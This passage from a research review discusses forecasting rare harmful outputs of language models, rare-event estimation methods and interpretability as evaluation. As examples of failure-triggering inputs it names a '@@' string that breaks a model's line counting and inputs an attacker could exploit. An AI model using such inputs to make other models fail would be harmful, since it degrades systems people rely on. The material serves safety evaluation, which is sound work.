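where $c$ and $b$ are constants that they fit to the riskiest test queries. Suppose the riskiest 1 query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then reduces the exponent of ten by a third, from 6 to 4, then to 2.7 and 1.8. The forecast for the riskiest query in 10,000 is therefore about 0.2 percent, and for the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7 percent. A developer could expect serious trouble from a large deployment even if no test query had produced a harmful answer.

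Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk of the single worst query, and 72 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test queries. The forecasts take little computation when the harmful answer is a fixed sentence, because one run of the model gives its probability. To cover harmful answers in any wording, the researchers had to sample at least a million answers, with 100 or more for each of 10,000 queries.

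Newer methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that estimates from 1,000 samples per query mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects the estimate for the change. The method requires access to the model's internals but no explanation of what they do. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses only outputs to estimate how often models write far too much or get stuck repeating themselves. Its average estimates agreed with direct sampling in all four cases checked.

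*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways to estimate the probability of an output too rare to sample. In small transformers, searching for inputs that produce the output worked better than extrapolating from the distribution of the model's logits. Both methods worked better than plain sampling, without relying on an explanation of what the model's components do.

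### Cost, coverage and false alarms

Forecasting failures from a model's outputs requires someone to specify the failure first. For example, estimating how often a model will explain how to make a dangerous chemical would not reveal that "@@" disrupts its line counting. Jones and colleagues also note that attackers may change their queries in response to the model, which would make the test queries unrepresentative.

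| Basis of the prediction | Cost | Coverage | Reported misses and false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting heads | Detailed study of one model, then short prompts | One task in one model | One string predicted, and it worked |
| Handling of first tokens | Analysis of early layers, partly repeated for each model | Inputs unlike the known failure | No success rate for the new inputs |
| Training objective | No internal analysis, only ordinary prompts | Several tasks and six models | Rare tasks had little effect on o1 unless they were hard |
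| Probabilities of outputs | From 100 queries to a million sampled answers | Failures named in advance, on similar queries | 34% of worst-query forecasts too low |

Researchers have made too few predictions from mechanisms to calculate a false alarm rate. If an account of a model yields one prediction and it succeeds, the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 5 percent. The planted shortcuts provide much more data, but the researchers did not have to discover those rules.

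Studying a mechanism can also uncover failures that hardly matter. Jones and colleagues raise this objection to another behavioural method, which searches for prompts that produce a given failure. Such a search can find cases too rare to come up in practice and miss common ones if it covers the wrong prompts. The objection also applies to "@@", since few people insert it into wrapped prose. It applies less to the inputs that Yona and colleagues found, because an attacker could use them deliberately.

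### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that explanations of a model's internals can serve as evaluations if they meet three scientific standards. An explanation must be falsifiable, meaning a test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning it holds across runs and new inputs; and predictive, meaning it specifies in advance what the model will do under given conditions. In their hypothetical example, a translation model represents professions and genders in overlapping ways. A researcher who noticed the overlap could write tests about female doctors before anyone had observed a biased translation.

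Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. They consider probes reproducible but are unsure whether probes are falsifiable or predictive. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because the features they find depend on their training data.

The account of line counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku does better than these ratings might suggest. It was falsifiable, because "@@" could have had no more effect than most other strings. It also led to a successful prediction, although the evidence that it is reproducible is incomplete. The account of the repeated-word failure led to a new class of inputs, but part of that account applies only to LLaMA-2. Both explanations suggested tests that nobody had run, which supports Lee and colleagues' main idea.

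The predictions in *Embers of Autoregression* also come close to meeting the three standards. They could have failed, their main result held in all six models, and they followed from an argument that did not depend on the test results. The standards therefore describe a good theory of a model's behaviour, whether or not it concerns the model's internals. But a mechanism can add detail that a general theory lacks. The training objective gives a reason to expect trouble with improbable text, but no particular reason to try "@@".

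An evaluation also has to establish how often a failure occurs and how serious it is, and neither of the two internal accounts provides this information. For the line-counting error, evaluators would have to measure how often code symbols appear in wrapped prose and how often the model then breaks a line in the wrong place. Both are behavioural measurements, and knowing about the counting heads can only help evaluators choose which texts to include.
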